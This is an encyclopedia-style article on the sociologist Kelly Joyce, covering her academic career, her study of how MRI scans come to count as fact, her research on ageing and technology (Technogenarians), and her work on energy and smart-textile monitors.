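# Kelly Joyce: career and research of a sociologist of science, technology and medicine

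## Training, posts and the center at Drexel

Kelly Joyce is a sociologist who studies how people design medical technology, how hospitals and patients use it, and why they trust its results. Since August 2025 she has been Dean of the College of Arts and Sciences at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, after thirteen years at Drexel University in Philadelphia. Her book on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), *Magnetic Appeal* (2008), won a prize from the medical sociology section of the American Sociological Association. She and the sociologist Meika Loe edited *Technogenarians* (2010), about how older people actively use and adapt technology. In the 2010s she also began studying algorithms and artificial intelligence.

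In all of this, Joyce tests common beliefs about technology against evidence. In an interview from her early years at Drexel, held in the online archive STS Infrastructures, she gave as examples the beliefs that a physical examination is less useful than an MRI scan, that old people cannot cope with technology, and that algorithms are going to run our lives.

Joyce's work belongs largely to science and technology studies (STS), which examines how social arrangements, values and institutions shape science and technology and are shaped by them. Many universities, including Drexel, use STS to mean "science, technology and society". Researchers in the field usually study sociotechnical systems, meaning technologies together with the people, organisations, rules and data that make them work.

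A supermarket self-checkout till, for example, depends on a list of product weights, someone's decision about how much error the scale should tolerate, the law about selling alcohol, and an attendant who comes over when the machine stops. Most shoppers think about none of this until it stops. STS researchers use the term black-boxing for the way people treat a technology as something that simply works and overlook the decisions and labour inside it. Ethnography is one way to reveal them. A researcher watches people at work or in daily life over a long period, such as some months near the tills, and usually interviews them too.

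Joyce sat on the editorial board of the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society* until the end of 2020. In *Infrastructuring ESTS*, the journal's incoming editors argued that academics overlook the time, labour and skill that go into running a journal.

### From anthropology to the National Science Foundation

Joyce's curriculum vitae (2021) lists a bachelor's degree in anthropology from Brown University and a doctorate in sociology from Boston College. She began teaching before she finished the doctorate. She was a lecturer in social studies at Harvard University from 1999 to 2002, and still held a dissertation fellowship from Boston College in 2000–01. Her earliest conference papers were on subjects that had little to do with medicine, including smell and the virtual body (1994) and gender and nation in Japanese animation (1996), and MRI first appears as a topic in 2000.

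The College of William and Mary, in Virginia, hired Joyce as an assistant professor in 2002 and made her an associate professor in 2008, the year *Magnetic Appeal* came out. The college gave her small grants, of between $2,000 and $5,000, for projects on MRI in Japan, the rise of radiology, Chagas disease (a parasitic infection) in Virginia, and medical ideas about candida, a yeast. In 2011–12, her last year at the college, she was its dean of undergraduate studies.

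Joyce kept her William and Mary post while working as a program director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's basic research outside medicine, from 2009 to 2011. The NSF borrows many of its program directors from universities for a few years at a time. They run the grant competition in a field, which involves finding outside experts to review proposals, convening the panel that discusses them, and recommending which ones to fund. Joyce already knew the process from serving on an NSF advisory panel in 2008–09.

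She worked in two programs. The Science, Technology and Society program, in the foundation's social science directorate, funded research on science and technology by historians, philosophers and social scientists. Ethics Education in Science and Engineering funded projects on how to teach ethics to future scientists and engineers, chiefly graduate students. It spanned the foundation's directorates, so running it involved working with engineers and natural scientists as well as ethicists.

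Joyce received the NSF Director's Award for Collaborative Integration in 2011 for the ethics program. The citation credits her with contributing to the education of ethical scientists, with collaboration between agencies, and with "extraordinary efforts in integrating ethical expertise with scientific knowledge". Joyce rightly lists it under administrative awards, since it does not measure her research.

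Her two years at the foundation seem to have influenced her later work. In the Drexel interview she said the NSF was interested in teams that put social scientists together with natural scientists, computer scientists and engineers, each bringing expertise the others lack. Most of her later grants were for teams of this kind. In 2013, two years after she left the foundation, its ethics program gave her $300,000 to study the ethics of algorithms. Her two years of handling other people's proposals to that program presumably helped her write her own. It is the only one of the nine external grants on her curriculum vitae that she led. A colleague, often an engineer, led each of the others.

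### From a master's program to a center

Drexel already had a program in science, technology and society when it recruited Joyce. In an October 2012 job advertisement, Drexel University (2012) described a "re-invigoration" of the program's research that included recruiting a new director in 2011. It did not name the director, who was probably Joyce. If so, she agreed to come during her last year at William and Mary and arrived in the fall of 2012.

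Joyce's job was to help build the master's degree, but she turned the program into a research center instead. In the interview, which she gave to Drexel's newsletter as a new arrival, she explained her move to the university by praising it as "nimble, eclectic, creative, community-centered and transformative". She gave a more concrete reason years later in *Triangle Talks with new CoAS Interim Dean Kelly Joyce* (Racu, 2021), an interview for Drexel's student newspaper. She recalled leaving a college she loved because Drexel was putting more money into the humanities and social sciences.

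The year of the center's founding is not entirely clear. Joyce dates her directorship from 2012, but the October 2012 advertisement mentions only a program, and in the interview where she presents the center as new, she is also congratulated on the algorithms grant, which began in September 2013. She probably ran the program from her arrival, and it became a center within the next year or so. UNC Greensboro's description of her as "founding director" is therefore accurate for the center, though STS at Drexel is older than the center.

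Joyce wanted the center to bring together faculty and students who study the social, ethical and political sides of science, technology and medicine. She also wanted to persuade a university known for engineering that the humanities and social sciences produce knowledge useful for designing and judging technologies, and do more than comment on them afterwards. On its website, Drexel lists faculty from anthropology, criminal justice, history, information sciences, philosophy, political science, public health and sociology, and says one of their questions is why people adopt some technologies and not others.

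Joyce sat on the committee that searched for two tenure-track STS professors in 2012–13, and chaired the searches for one more in 2013–14 and another in 2016–17. The center shared faculty with departments. Chloe Silverman and Alison Kenner, who both joined in 2013, split their posts between politics and the center. STS Infrastructures' *Complex Inquiry* describes the center's research by 2018 as including smart infrastructure for cities, AI in healthcare and environmental data. Silverman was studying the collapse of honey bee colonies.

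Drexel University's *Science, Technology, and Society MS* lists 45 credits for the master's degree, 24 of them in required courses, and a 500-word application essay on the issues the applicant hoped to study. Joyce taught the introduction to the field and the research methods course, among others. She supervised or examined theses on robotic surgery, the Japanese names of plants and animals, and the history of an American collection of microbes.

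Kenner and Nobles (2018), writing about the center in *Student Scholars*, say that students are central there and that faculty publish with them. This is the center's own account, but Joyce's list of publications supports it in at least one case. She chaired Melanie Jeske's master's thesis on obesity and the concept of health in 2014–15, and the two published three articles together on the experience of illness in 2019 and 2020.

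The center also ran workshops. One in April 2014 brought together people who measure environmental exposures to look for common ground among their methods. In November 2016, the Philadelphia Energy Futures Summit brought together STS scholars, city officials, nonprofit leaders and local media. According to the account on STS Infrastructures, the summit aimed to think about energy as a sociotechnical system and to influence the city's next steps. A third workshop, held in May 2018 with NSF funding, brought together STS scholars and researchers on law and society.

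### Who has led the center, and where it stands

Joyce was director from 2012 to 2018, according to UNC Greensboro's *Dr. Kelly Joyce*. Her own curriculum vitae also ends the directorship in 2018, and Silverman's curriculum vitae shows Silverman taking over in July 2018 and staying until October 2021. Drexel University's profile, *Kelly Joyce, PhD*, is out of date. It still lists Joyce as director, including in a news item from 2021 or later about her research on artificial intelligence.

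The next director was Kristene Unsworth, an information scientist who had been Joyce's partner on the algorithms grant. Drexel University's *Kris Unsworth, PhD, Named Director of Center for Science, Technology & Society* (2021), published in November, gives that fall as the start of the appointment, which is consistent with the end of Silverman's term. Unsworth stayed until 2026, according to Drexel University's *Kristene Unsworth, PhD*. Drexel University's directory of politics faculty now lists a professor of politics as director. This is probably Kenner, whose initials match the e-mail address in the entry and whose post was already split between politics and the center.

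The center has continued for eight years since its founder stepped down as director. She had come to Drexel to build the master's degree, but the university stopped admitting students to it after the fall term of 2018, a few months after she left the post. Drexel's notice gives no reason. Undergraduates can still take a minor, which requires at least 24 credits from six to eight courses in two or more subjects, according to Drexel University's *Minor in Science, Technology and Society*. Drexel University's *Research* lists continuing work under the headings of environment and sustainability, health and medicine, and "Information, Identity and Networks".

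Drexel University's *Science, Technology & Society Events* advertised an April 28, 2026 discussion of *The Science of Repair*, Gwen Ottinger's book on how science can help combat injustice. The speaker was Emily York of James Madison University, who had earlier led a project on teaching ethical reasoning to science students. Joyce was one of the project's co-investigators.

### Gas pipelines and energy workers

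Joyce has also studied energy, her one large subject outside medicine, ageing and computing, with Diane Sicotte, a fellow sociologist at Drexel. Their 2017 article *Not a "Petro Metro"* is about a plan to make Philadelphia a hub for natural gas from the Marcellus Shale, the gas-bearing rock under much of Pennsylvania. The plan called for building pipelines and petrochemical plants and selling the city's publicly owned gas utility. The mayor backed the sale, but environmental groups, climate groups and local labour unions opposed it, and the city council refused to authorise it.

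Sicotte and Joyce used archives, participant observation and content analysis, and they credit local resistance with blocking the plan. They trace the sequence of events, but with one city and no comparison case they cannot say how much of the outcome was due to the protesters and how much to other factors, such as the terms of the sale. They are more cautious about the future and treat the episode as part of a longer struggle over fracking.

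Unions had helped stop the sale, and the pair next studied how union members see the US energy system and where it is heading. The NSF funded this work, the Labor and Energy Project, with $345,270. Drexel University reports in-depth interviews with more than 100 union members and leaders in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York. Such interviews are good for learning why people welcome or dread a move away from fossil fuels, but they are a poor guide to how many workers hold each view. The project led to two reports in 2021 on clean energy and jobs, one for Pennsylvania and one for Philadelphia, and to a journal article in 2022, all three written with Arielle Hesse.

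### Professional offices and deanships

Joyce's longest professional service has been in the Science, Knowledge and Technology section of the American Sociological Association, which is for sociologists who study science. In *Situating STS and Thinking Ahead*, an essay on the section's founding, Clarke (2016) stresses how diverse the groups interested in it were. Joyce was the section's secretary and treasurer from 2005 to 2008 and organised its mentoring program the year after. Members elected her chair for September 2022 to August 2023. She also held an elected seat on the association's national council from 2012 to 2015, and in 2020 she joined the committee on scientific freedom and responsibility of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

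At Drexel she became interim dean of the College of Arts and Sciences on June 1, 2021, when the previous dean left for another university, and held the post until August 31, 2022. She told Racu that she wanted to hire tenure-track faculty again after several lean years, and to see whether majors could require fewer credits, because students had complained that it was very hard to take two majors. She expected to stay about a year and then go back to being a professor.

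She did go back, but then left for UNC Greensboro, which announced in April 2025 that, after a national search, it had appointed her dean of its College of Arts and Sciences from August 1 (UNC Greensboro, 2025). She is also a professor in its department of sociology, criminology and justice studies. In her first message to the college, Joyce (2025) promised undergraduates more paid research, starting with ten students who would work on faculty projects in 2026.

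That September, UNC Greensboro (2025) asked its new deans about the most exciting or unexpected place their careers had taken them. Joyce chose her study of MRI in Japan, for which William and Mary had given her $4,000 in 2003. She was fascinated that the same profession, working with the same machine, could give it such different meanings and uses in another country.

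## The study of MRI: how a scan comes to count as fact

Joyce studied MRI in the United States from 1999 to 2006, starting before the project in Japan. She wanted to know why doctors, patients and courts treat a scan as a plain fact about the body, even though the people who make scans know how many decisions go into each one. She published the results in two articles and then in *Magnetic Appeal*.

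### From the body to a diagnosis

MRI depends on hydrogen, which is in water and fat throughout the body. Each hydrogen nucleus spins and behaves like a tiny magnet. When a patient lies inside the scanner's large magnet, the nuclei absorb energy from radio waves of the right frequency, which they later release. In *From Numbers to Pictures*, Joyce (2006) compares this to a tuning fork that starts to hum when someone strikes another fork of the same pitch nearby.

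The scanner measures how quickly the nuclei release the energy. The two measurements, called the T1 and T2 relaxation times, differ from one tissue to another. Extra coils, called gradients, make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others. The frequency at which a nucleus responds depends on the strength of the field around it, so the computer can use the frequency to work out where in the body a signal came from. At this stage the scan is a set of numbers, each with a position. Software then turns each number into a shade of grey to make the picture.

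For *Appealing Images*, Joyce (2005) combined ethnography at three imaging sites in the northeastern United States with interviews of 48 physicians and technologists to see what people do at each stage. Technologists run the scanner. They first divide the part of the body under study into slices and choose how thick the slices should be, how many to take and how large an area to cover. They then spend the examination, which usually lasts 20 to 50 minutes, at a computer in the next room.

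These choices affect what a doctor can see. A small lesion may disappear in a thick slice. Thin slices give more detail but take longer, and if they lie too close together, the radio waves meant for one slice also excite nuclei in the next. This causes "cross talk", a scatter of tiny white dots in the picture. But leaving space between the slices can hide a lesion. One technologist told Joyce that someone who knew where a lesion was could position the slices so that it fell in a gap, and nobody looking through the pictures would see it.

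A radiologist, usually working alone, then writes a report on the pictures. The radiologist must decide whether each odd shape is disease, a harmless peculiarity of the patient, or an artifact, a mark left by the scanning process. An artifact called cross talk can look like multiple sclerosis. Doctors call bright spots they cannot explain "unidentified bright objects", and one doctor had a professor who called harmless oddities "old friends". Another doctor guessed that a very good radiologist might describe the brain scans of 20 out of 100 outwardly normal people as not quite normal.

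A radiologist told Joyce about a near miss. On the day a surgeon was due to remove a tumour from a patient's pineal gland, deep in the brain, the surgeon showed the radiologist the film to make sure they agreed. She recognised the apparent tumour as an artifact caused by flowing fluid, and the patient did not have the operation.

The referring doctor makes the final judgement, and has to weigh the scan report against the physical examination, the patient's history and other tests. A neurologist told Joyce that the scan looks normal in up to a quarter of multiple sclerosis cases, which is why the neurologist would usually trust the examination over the scan. A scan may also show a bright spot in the brain that is unrelated to the patient's headache, and the doctor has to explain this.

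When Joyce was writing, American rules left most of these choices open. No policy set standards for slice thickness. Most states allowed any licensed physician to write the report, and one technologist traced a badly mistaken report on a pelvic scan to a brain-imaging specialist on duty that day. Insurers usually paid for only one reading, although Joyce cites research showing that two readers do better. That research was on mammograms (breast X-rays), so it supports her point about MRI only by analogy.

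### How the numbers became a grey picture

In the fall of 2000, Joyce interviewed four scientists who had worked on early MRI: the chemist Paul Lauterbur, the physician Raymond Damadian, the engineer Larry Crooks and the physicist John Mallard. She also read scientific papers, patents and newspapers from the period. She wanted to show that the grey pictures hospitals now use were not inevitable.

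Physicists had known since the 1930s that nuclei absorb and release energy in this way, and called the effect nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Chemists later used it to identify molecules. In 1971 Damadian reported that cancerous and normal tissue from rats had different relaxation times. He hoped for a test that would replace surgery and biopsies, and he thought of its results as numbers. Neither his article nor the patent application he filed in 1972 mentioned making a picture.

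Lauterbur had the idea of making a picture in September 1971, while watching another researcher try to repeat Damadian's experiment. He doubted that medicine had much use for another way to test tissue samples. But normal tissues also differed from one another, and he wondered whether he could map the differences inside a living body. He worked out how to do it with gradients and published the method in 1973. The British physicist Peter Mansfield independently had a similar idea, though he wanted to map crystals. Lauterbur and Mansfield won the Nobel Prize in 2003.

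Joyce explains these differences with "professional vision", the anthropologist Charles Goodwin's term for the way a profession teaches its members what to notice and how to represent it. Damadian was an American doctor working when President Nixon had made curing cancer a national goal, while chemists like Lauterbur were used to presenting NMR results as graphs.

For the rest of the 1970s, research teams published both numbers and pictures. Damadian told Joyce that the numbers showed the size of a difference better than the brightness of a dot could. The pictures were in bright colours, including red, yellow and green. On the scanner built at the University of California, San Francisco, where Crooks worked, a user could point to any spot in the picture and read its number.

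This changed in the early 1980s, when hospitals had to decide which department should run the new machines. Specialists in nuclear medicine and pathology were used to chemical measurements and had a reasonable claim. Radiologists won, partly because their professional organisations had lobbied for years to control the reading of medical images, and partly because the machines were too large and expensive for doctors in private practice. Hospitals soon stopped printing the numbers, and on newer machines users had to enter a series of commands to find them.

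Radiologists also wanted the pictures in grey. Mallard recalled that they "couldn't abide by colours", since they had trained on grey X-rays, and Lauterbur pointed out that their equipment used black and white film. A better reason, given by both Damadian and Crooks, was that colour can mislead the eye, because two nearly equal numbers look very different if the software makes one yellow and the other blue.

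The word "nuclear" was dropped for a different reason. It referred only to the nuclei of atoms, but the machines were reaching American hospitals soon after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, at the height of the campaign against nuclear weapons. Patients and people living near hospitals were wary. American doctors and administrators promoted the name "magnetic resonance imaging", and the rest of the world adopted it, although some European scientists still complained to Joyce about "American silliness". Joyce adds that the new name made people think of the machine as an imaging device. This is probably an exaggeration, since she reports that scientists were already calling the technique "nuclear magnetic resonance imaging" by the end of the 1970s.

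The interviews took place about two decades after the events. Joyce did not interview radiologists for this article, so the interview evidence about them comes from scientists who dealt with them. Still, Mallard, Lauterbur and Crooks, who worked in separate laboratories, agree about the radiologists' influence, and early publications confirm that teams once used colours and numbers.

Joyce has much better evidence for the radiologists' part in shaping MRI than for her wider claim that it took its form from a culture increasingly devoted to images. She compares the scientists' bright colours to Pop Art and 1970s television, but quotes none of them saying they had either in mind. The pictures then turned grey while television stayed in colour, a difference she attributes to radiologists' training. The comparison cannot test her theory if resemblances to popular culture count for it but differences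 do not count against it.

### Three ways of talking about a scan

Joyce found three common ways of talking about MRI in magazines, popular science books and exhibits. One is to treat the picture as the body itself, as when the magazine *FDA Consumer* wrote in 1999 that MRI "provides a look into the body". Another is to present scans as progress over the physical examination. In the same article, a cancer patient whose doctor sometimes tapped on her stomach to check for signs of the disease compared tapping and scanning to "the caveman to the year 2000". The third is to describe MRI as an agent that knows and tells things, as when *The New York Times* reported in 2002 that an MRI examination "revealed" a partial tear in a football player's knee.

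All three ways of talking appear in a short film at Epcot, a Disney theme park in Florida. The film was part of an exhibit that Disney sponsored with the Radiological Society of North America. The narrator begins with "Let's let the MRI tell the story" and goes on to say that MRI has "eliminated guesswork from diagnosis". An Olympic athlete with an injured ankle is worried about competing. The doctor studies the scan and announces that the injury is not a problem. The athlete smiles, and the film ends with the athlete at the Games.

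Judging by Joyce's fieldwork, the film leaves out several steps. A technologist would have had to choose the slices, and a small injury might not have shown up in thick ones. A radiologist would normally have written a report, and a colleague might have disagreed with it. The athlete's doctor would have asked how the injury happened, felt the ankle, and then decided whether anything in the pictures mattered.

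The film's doctor may still be right, since most of the detailed cases in *Appealing Images* concern the brain, and Joyce has no figures on how often ankle scans mislead doctors. The film is close to an advertisement, since radiologists helped pay for it, and it is not evidence of what visitors believed before or after seeing it.

It is hard to tell from people's words how much they trust scans. Doctors and technologists used the same phrases as the magazines, and one physician told Joyce that MRI was "really the same as the anatomy labs". Yet they also explained to her how much a picture depends on its settings. If they could talk this way without being fooled, a newspaper reader could too. A reporter who writes that a scan "revealed" a tear may just be saving space. Joyce acknowledges that she does not know whether journalists believe what they write.

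She argues that such talk still has effects. If people think of a scan as a window into the body, they will see nothing odd in a system that sets no standards for slices and pays only one reader. She is sensibly cautious in saying that the talk helps to sustain these policies but does not cause them. Mammography is hard to fit with her argument. A mammogram is also a medical picture, but in 1992 Congress passed a law that lets inspectors check a clinic's positive readings against biopsies. Joyce mentions the law in a note and suggests that breast cancer activists may have influenced it. Organised patients may matter more to regulation than the way people talk about pictures.

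Joyce's conclusion that scans "produce" the inner body rather than reveal it has a larger problem. If she means that the picture depends on people's choices as well as on the patient, her evidence is strong. But a picture can depend on many choices and still be accurate. A meat thermometer usually gives the right temperature, even though the manufacturer chose how to calibrate it and the cook chose where to insert it.

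If Joyce means that there is no independent fact for the scan to get right or wrong, her own examples count against her. The pineal "tumour" was a mistake because the patient had no tumour, as a better reading of the same film showed. She also calls normal-looking scans of patients with multiple sclerosis "misleading and inaccurate", which makes sense only if the patients really have the disease. Her evidence supports the more modest interpretation, which is enough for most of her practical points about training, second readings and standards.

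### Why doctors order so many scans

*Magnetic Appeal* (2008) covers the history of MRI, its popular image and the work in imaging units, and adds a chapter on the economics. Joyce argues that American medicine relies too much on MRI. William & Mary's *Kelly Joyce pens award-winning book on MRI* gives her reasons. Doctors told her they had too little time to examine each patient thoroughly by hand, so they ordered a scan. Under fee-for-service payment, hospitals earn money for each scan. Doctors also fear malpractice suits, and courts tend to look favourably on MRI. Americans love both pictures and advanced machines, and Joyce thinks judges and insurers do too.

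Fee-for-service payment may affect the quality of scans as well as their number. Joyce pointed out in 2005 that a unit using thicker slices can scan more patients in a day, and so earn more, but the images show less detail. She added that fear of lawsuits might limit this practice. That fear may therefore lead doctors to order more scans and hospitals to make them more carefully. The financial incentive is clear enough, but Joyce did not measure its effect by comparing the settings at units under more and less financial pressure.

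Joyce told William & Mary that MRI is "a wonderful technology" with an important place in medicine, because it lets doctors diagnose diseases that once required surgery to diagnose. The abstract of *Magnetic Appeal* calls it "clearly a valuable medical technique". But she thinks people expect more of it than it can deliver, and forget that someone still has to combine the scan with everything else the doctor knows about the patient.

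Joyce's figures on MRI use are now out of date. According to Burfoot's (2009) review of *Magnetic Appeal*, the book puts the share of Americans examined by MRI at 10% in 2005, up from 3.5% a decade earlier. This probably counts scans rather than people, since some people have several in a year. The OECD's *Health: Key Tables* records 85.6 scans per 1,000 Americans in 2005. By 2021 the rate was 107.6, about a quarter higher, according to the OECD data in Gunja, Gumas and Williams (2023), *U.S. Health Care from a Global Perspective, 2022*.

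The comparison with other countries complicates Joyce's explanation. William & Mary's 2010 article states that only Japan used MRI more than the United States. That may be a confusion of scans with scanners. According to the OECD's *Diagnostic technologies*, Japan has the most scanners per person and the United States the second most. But Gunja and colleagues report that Japan, Germany, Norway and France all perform more scans per person than the United States. Short appointments and a love of pictures could exist anywhere, but American malpractice law cannot explain the higher rates in these other countries.

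A high rate does not prove over-reliance either. The OECD says there is no international benchmark for the right number of scanners, and that too few mean long waits while too many may lead to costly scans that do patients little good. To show overuse, researchers have to check whether individual scans were justified. The OECD cites a Swedish study that did this for 13,075 MRI and CT examinations (CT scans use X-rays), judging them against European guidelines. The study rated 76% of the MRI examinations as appropriate. About a quarter did not get this rating, which fits Joyce's suspicion, although the study is from another country and many years later.

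Even an appropriate scan may not help the patient. Researchers would need to compare radiologists' reports with what surgeons or later tests found to learn how accurate scans are. They would need to follow similar patients with and without scans to learn whether scans improve health. Interviews and observation cannot answer either question. They can show where mistakes enter and why nobody catches them, which helps researchers decide what to measure. But Joyce's cases are ones that people remembered and chose to tell her, and nobody knows how many uneventful scans there were for each one. One radiologist told her that studies suggested radiologists may miss 35% of the findings in an image, but the radiologist was recalling other people's research, and *Appealing Images* does not test the figure.

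### What reviewers made of the book

Annette Burfoot, a sociologist at Queen's University in Canada, calls the book's information "incredibly rich, detailed, and fascinating" but says that Joyce promised more than she delivered. Joyce touches on Marxism, Michel Foucault's ideas about power, and actor-network theory, an STS approach that traces how people and things jointly produce a result, but Burfoot thinks she develops none of them. As an example, Burfoot cites a remark that technologists and radiologists find ways to resist the mechanisation of their work, which Joyce offers as an engagement with Foucault. The criticism seems fair, and it also applies to the history of the grey pictures, where the theory about visual culture adds little to a convincing account of who wanted what.

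Burfoot also notes that the book does not specify how many medical professionals Joyce interviewed. *Appealing Images* gives a figure of 48 but does not say how many were radiologists, referring doctors or technologists. The total for the book may be higher, because Joyce continued her research after the article came out.

Joy Hirsch, a brain-imaging scientist at Columbia University, reviewed *Magnetic Appeal* more favourably, praising its comprehensive account of how scanner sales, hospital finances, insurance codes and research policy fit together (Hirsch 2009). Someone from a radiology department found nothing to correct in Joyce's description of the work, which is a good sign for its accuracy. But Hirsch seems not to have taken up the book's main argument. The review mentions the dangers of overinterpretation and false expectations early on, then spends most of its space on the promise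 of new kinds of imaging. It ends by attributing to the book the assumption that seeing is the basis for advances in biology, although Joyce wrote the book to question how readily people make that assumption.

The book won the 2010 Eliot Freidson Outstanding Publication Award, which covered work from 2008 and 2009. Joyce told William & Mary that she did not know who had nominated it. She said she had tried to keep the story complicated but readable, and gave much of the credit to the technologists and radiologists who had talked frankly about their jobs.

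## Research on ageing, illness and wearable devices

Joyce first published on ageing in 2006, while finishing her research on MRI. She and the sociologist Laura Mamo thought researchers and designers too often saw old people as passive recipients of care. Companies were selling them drugs, entertainment devices and equipment for living at home, but STS scholars had mostly neglected age.

Joyce and Mamo called their chapter "Graying the Cyborg". In 1985, the feminist theorist Donna Haraway had used the cyborg, which is part organism and part machine, to argue that people cannot neatly separate bodies from technology. Joyce and Mamo wanted STS to study people like a woman of eighty with a hearing aid and a box of daily pills, who also relies on technology to keep her body working, although cyborgs in films are usually young men.

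In *Graying the Cyborg Revisited*, Oudshoorn (2020) describes the chapter as a research agenda that was still valid fourteen years later. Joyce and Mamo asked scholars to study how science and technology shape what ageing means, how prejudice against old people gets into the design and marketing of devices, and how old people themselves make sense of those devices. They also asked them to consider age together with gender, race, class and sexuality. Joyce's curriculum vitae lists a 2007 article, written with Mamo and John Williamson, about discrimination against old people in technology and science.

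The gerontologist Robert Butler coined the word "ageism" for discrimination against old people in 1969, on the model of racism and sexism. Joyce and Loe (2010), in *A sociological approach to ageing, technology and health*, find it in people's beliefs, in how they treat one another and in the policies of institutions. They add that old people may come to share it. They write "old" to take the stigma out of the word. They are wary of the phrase "successful ageing" because it makes youthful looks and an able body the goal and leaves each person responsible for reaching it.

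### The argument of *Technogenarians*

Joyce and Loe's article is the introduction to *Technogenarians*. They took the title from the science writer Cynthia Fox, who used the word in 2001 to describe well-off baby boomers for whom companies were developing new devices. Joyce and Loe widened it to mean any old person who uses technology, whether a companion robot or a can opener, to create or maintain health in daily life.

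This definition covers nearly every old person. Joyce and Loe apply it to people who have cosmetic surgery to look younger, adapt their walking aids, or criticise the devices that experts recommend. The claim that old people are technogenarians is therefore true almost by definition. The book's eleven studies provide more useful evidence, showing what people did with particular technologies and why.

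Joyce and Loe wanted the studies to help explain two trends. One is medicalisation, in which people come to define and handle a condition or part of life as a medical matter. Anti-ageing medicine takes this furthest by treating ageing as a disease. The American Academy of Anti-Aging Medicine, founded in 1993, reported about 20,000 members in 2009, although the American Medical Association did not recognise the field. The other trend is gerontechnology, the design of devices and buildings for old people. A company that makes stair lifts, for example, accepts that bodies change and adapts the house to them. Joyce and Loe point out that both industries offer old people solutions to buy.

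They give Alzheimer's disease as an example of medicalisation, writing that a normal part of ageing became a disease in the 1960s and 1970s. This is a weak example. Doctors did change how they classified memory loss, but those who had called severe memory loss normal may have been overlooking a disease.

In one of the studies, Loe interviewed American women in their nineties who lived at home. They used technologies as different as slow cookers, cars and computers to get about, keep in touch with people and look after their health. They adjusted some and rejected others, drawing on skills learned over a lifetime of caring for other people.

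Denise Copelton observed a hospital-sponsored walking club and interviewed its members. Health experts praised pedometers, which count steps, as a way to reach fitness goals. The walkers cared more about company, and they did not take to pedometers because the step counts encouraged them to compete and rank one another. Without knowing why, a manufacturer might have concluded that the device was too complicated for them.

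Louis Neven followed the development of a robot called iRo in the Netherlands, including its trials with older people. As the study's title, "But obviously not for me", suggests, a tester may politely agree that a robot would suit other old people without wanting to own one. A designer could mistake this agreement for demand.

Johanna Wigg compared the use of locked doors and motion detectors to deal with wandering at American homes for people with dementia. Wigg argues that some kinds of surveillance mainly control people, while others give them more freedom to walk about. Rejecting all monitoring as an invasion of privacy may leave residents behind locked doors.

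### Frailty, cost and unequal access

These studies are good evidence against the view that old people cannot cope with technology, but their participants are not typical of old people in general. Loe interviewed women who still lived at home in their nineties, so she could not include those who had moved to a nursing home because they could no longer use the cooker or the car. Copelton's walkers were all fit enough to join a walking club. A reader who generalised from these groups would underestimate frailty among old people.

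Cost is a further problem. Joyce and Loe say that inequalities of class, race, gender and sexuality affect who uses these technologies. They describe one expensive example, an Oregon retirement community called Oatfield Estates. Residents wear badges that let staff and relatives follow their movements, and monitors in the beds and chairs record their sleep and weight. Oatfield charged $4,300 a month in 2008, and it did not accept Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes, because it considered the payments too low. Joyce and Loe put these financial details in an endnote. Judging by their summaries, none of the eleven studies is mainly about who can afford the technology.

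Oudshoorn thinks Joyce and Mamo paid too little attention to technology inside the body, since they mentioned heart implants only briefly. In the United States, people aged 80 and over receive a fifth of all implanted defibrillators, which give the heart a shock when it beats dangerously fast. A person cannot turn off a defibrillator the way they can stop using a walking stick or taking a pill.

When the battery is nearly empty, the implant beeps at a set time in the morning, and the person has to notice. Most of the people Oudshoorn interviewed first thought the sound came from something else, such as a phone, a watch or a passing ambulance. Some identified it by switching off every electronic device in the house or by listening in the bathroom, where it was quieter. Joyce and Loe describe this kind of inventiveness. But the beep is soft and high-pitched, and many old people have lost too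 much hearing to notice it.

Oudshoorn still counts people with implants as technogenarians, and asks researchers to study who does and does not have the means to cope. The beep also supports Joyce and Mamo's original complaint about design. Many of the manufacturer's main customers cannot hear this warning, which suggests that the manufacturer did not consider them when choosing it.

### Who decides what old people need

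Joyce's later work on ageing pays more attention to designers and policymakers. *Aging*, a chapter by Joyce, Peine and colleagues (2016) in a handbook of science and technology studies, reviews research on the subject. According to Oudshoorn's summary, it distinguishes studies of how visions of the future portray old age, studies of how designers build those visions into products, and studies of whether old people have any part in the design.

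Two of Joyce's co-authors on the chapter, Alexander Peine and Louis Neven, had already criticised what they called "design paternalism". Designers who work this way assume that old people dislike or do not understand technology, and should accept what experts offer. The resulting products suit only a small group. Peine and Neven have also studied electric bicycles, a technology that older riders helped to spread.

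Politicians often promise a "triple win", in which new technology improves old people's lives, creates businesses and helps the economy grow. Joyce and her co-authors are among the scholars who criticise this promise because, according to Oudshoorn, it portrays old people as frail and impaired and overlooks how far technology already shapes what people understand by old age. Oudshoorn gives the example of strangers who have learned to see a pacemaker as a sign of age, and who tell young women with pacemakers that they are too young to have one.

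In 2020 Joyce published a chapter with the subtitle "Whose Future? Whose Definition of Ageing?". In May 2022 she gave a plenary talk on ageing and artificial intelligence at a symposium on ageing bodies and technology. She asked in the talk's title where the social science research was.

Other scholars have argued the point about inequality more strongly. Dalmer, Ellison and colleagues (2022) argue that promoters' optimism about digital technology for old people may hide social inequality, ageist bias and the exploitation of women who do care work. One of the co-authors, Barbara Marshall, wrote a study for *Technogenarians*. Any account that concentrates on what old people do for themselves also leaves out care work, such as the help somebody must give when a fall detector sends an alarm.

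Joyce, Loe and Diamond-Brown (2026), in *Science, technology and ageing*, name social inequality, ageism and the desire for control among their main themes. They apply these themes to drugs and assistive technologies built into people's surroundings. They keep the word "technogenarians", but now say explicitly that old people's use or refusal of a technology can reinforce assumptions about old age as well as resist them. This improves on the earlier introduction, which tended to present whatever old people did as creative.

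### Clothes that monitor patients

Joyce has also studied monitoring during birth and newborn care. At Drexel she joined a team developing smart textiles, garments that use sensors and fabric to measure what the body is doing and send the data to a computer. The team's "bellyband" was for women in labour. Hospitals usually strap wired sensors to a woman's abdomen to record her contractions and the baby's heart rate. The "babyband" was meant to replace the heart and breathing monitor in neonatal intensive care.

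Drexel University's *Smart Fabric Bellyband* explains how the team knitted an antenna of conductive yarn into the band and connected it to a small radio tag. The tag needs no battery because it takes its power from a nearby reader's radio signal. Without wires, the woman can move more easily. Joyce was the only social scientist among the nine collaborators, who included engineers, a designer, a paediatrician and an obstetrician.

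In *Smart textiles*, Joyce (2019) used focus groups and fieldwork to find out what potential users thought of the two devices. She concludes that smart textiles blur the line between hospital and home, making medicalisation "cozy" and surveillance feel friendly. She links this to a wider trend of hospitals making their rooms more homelike while tying patients more closely into data systems.

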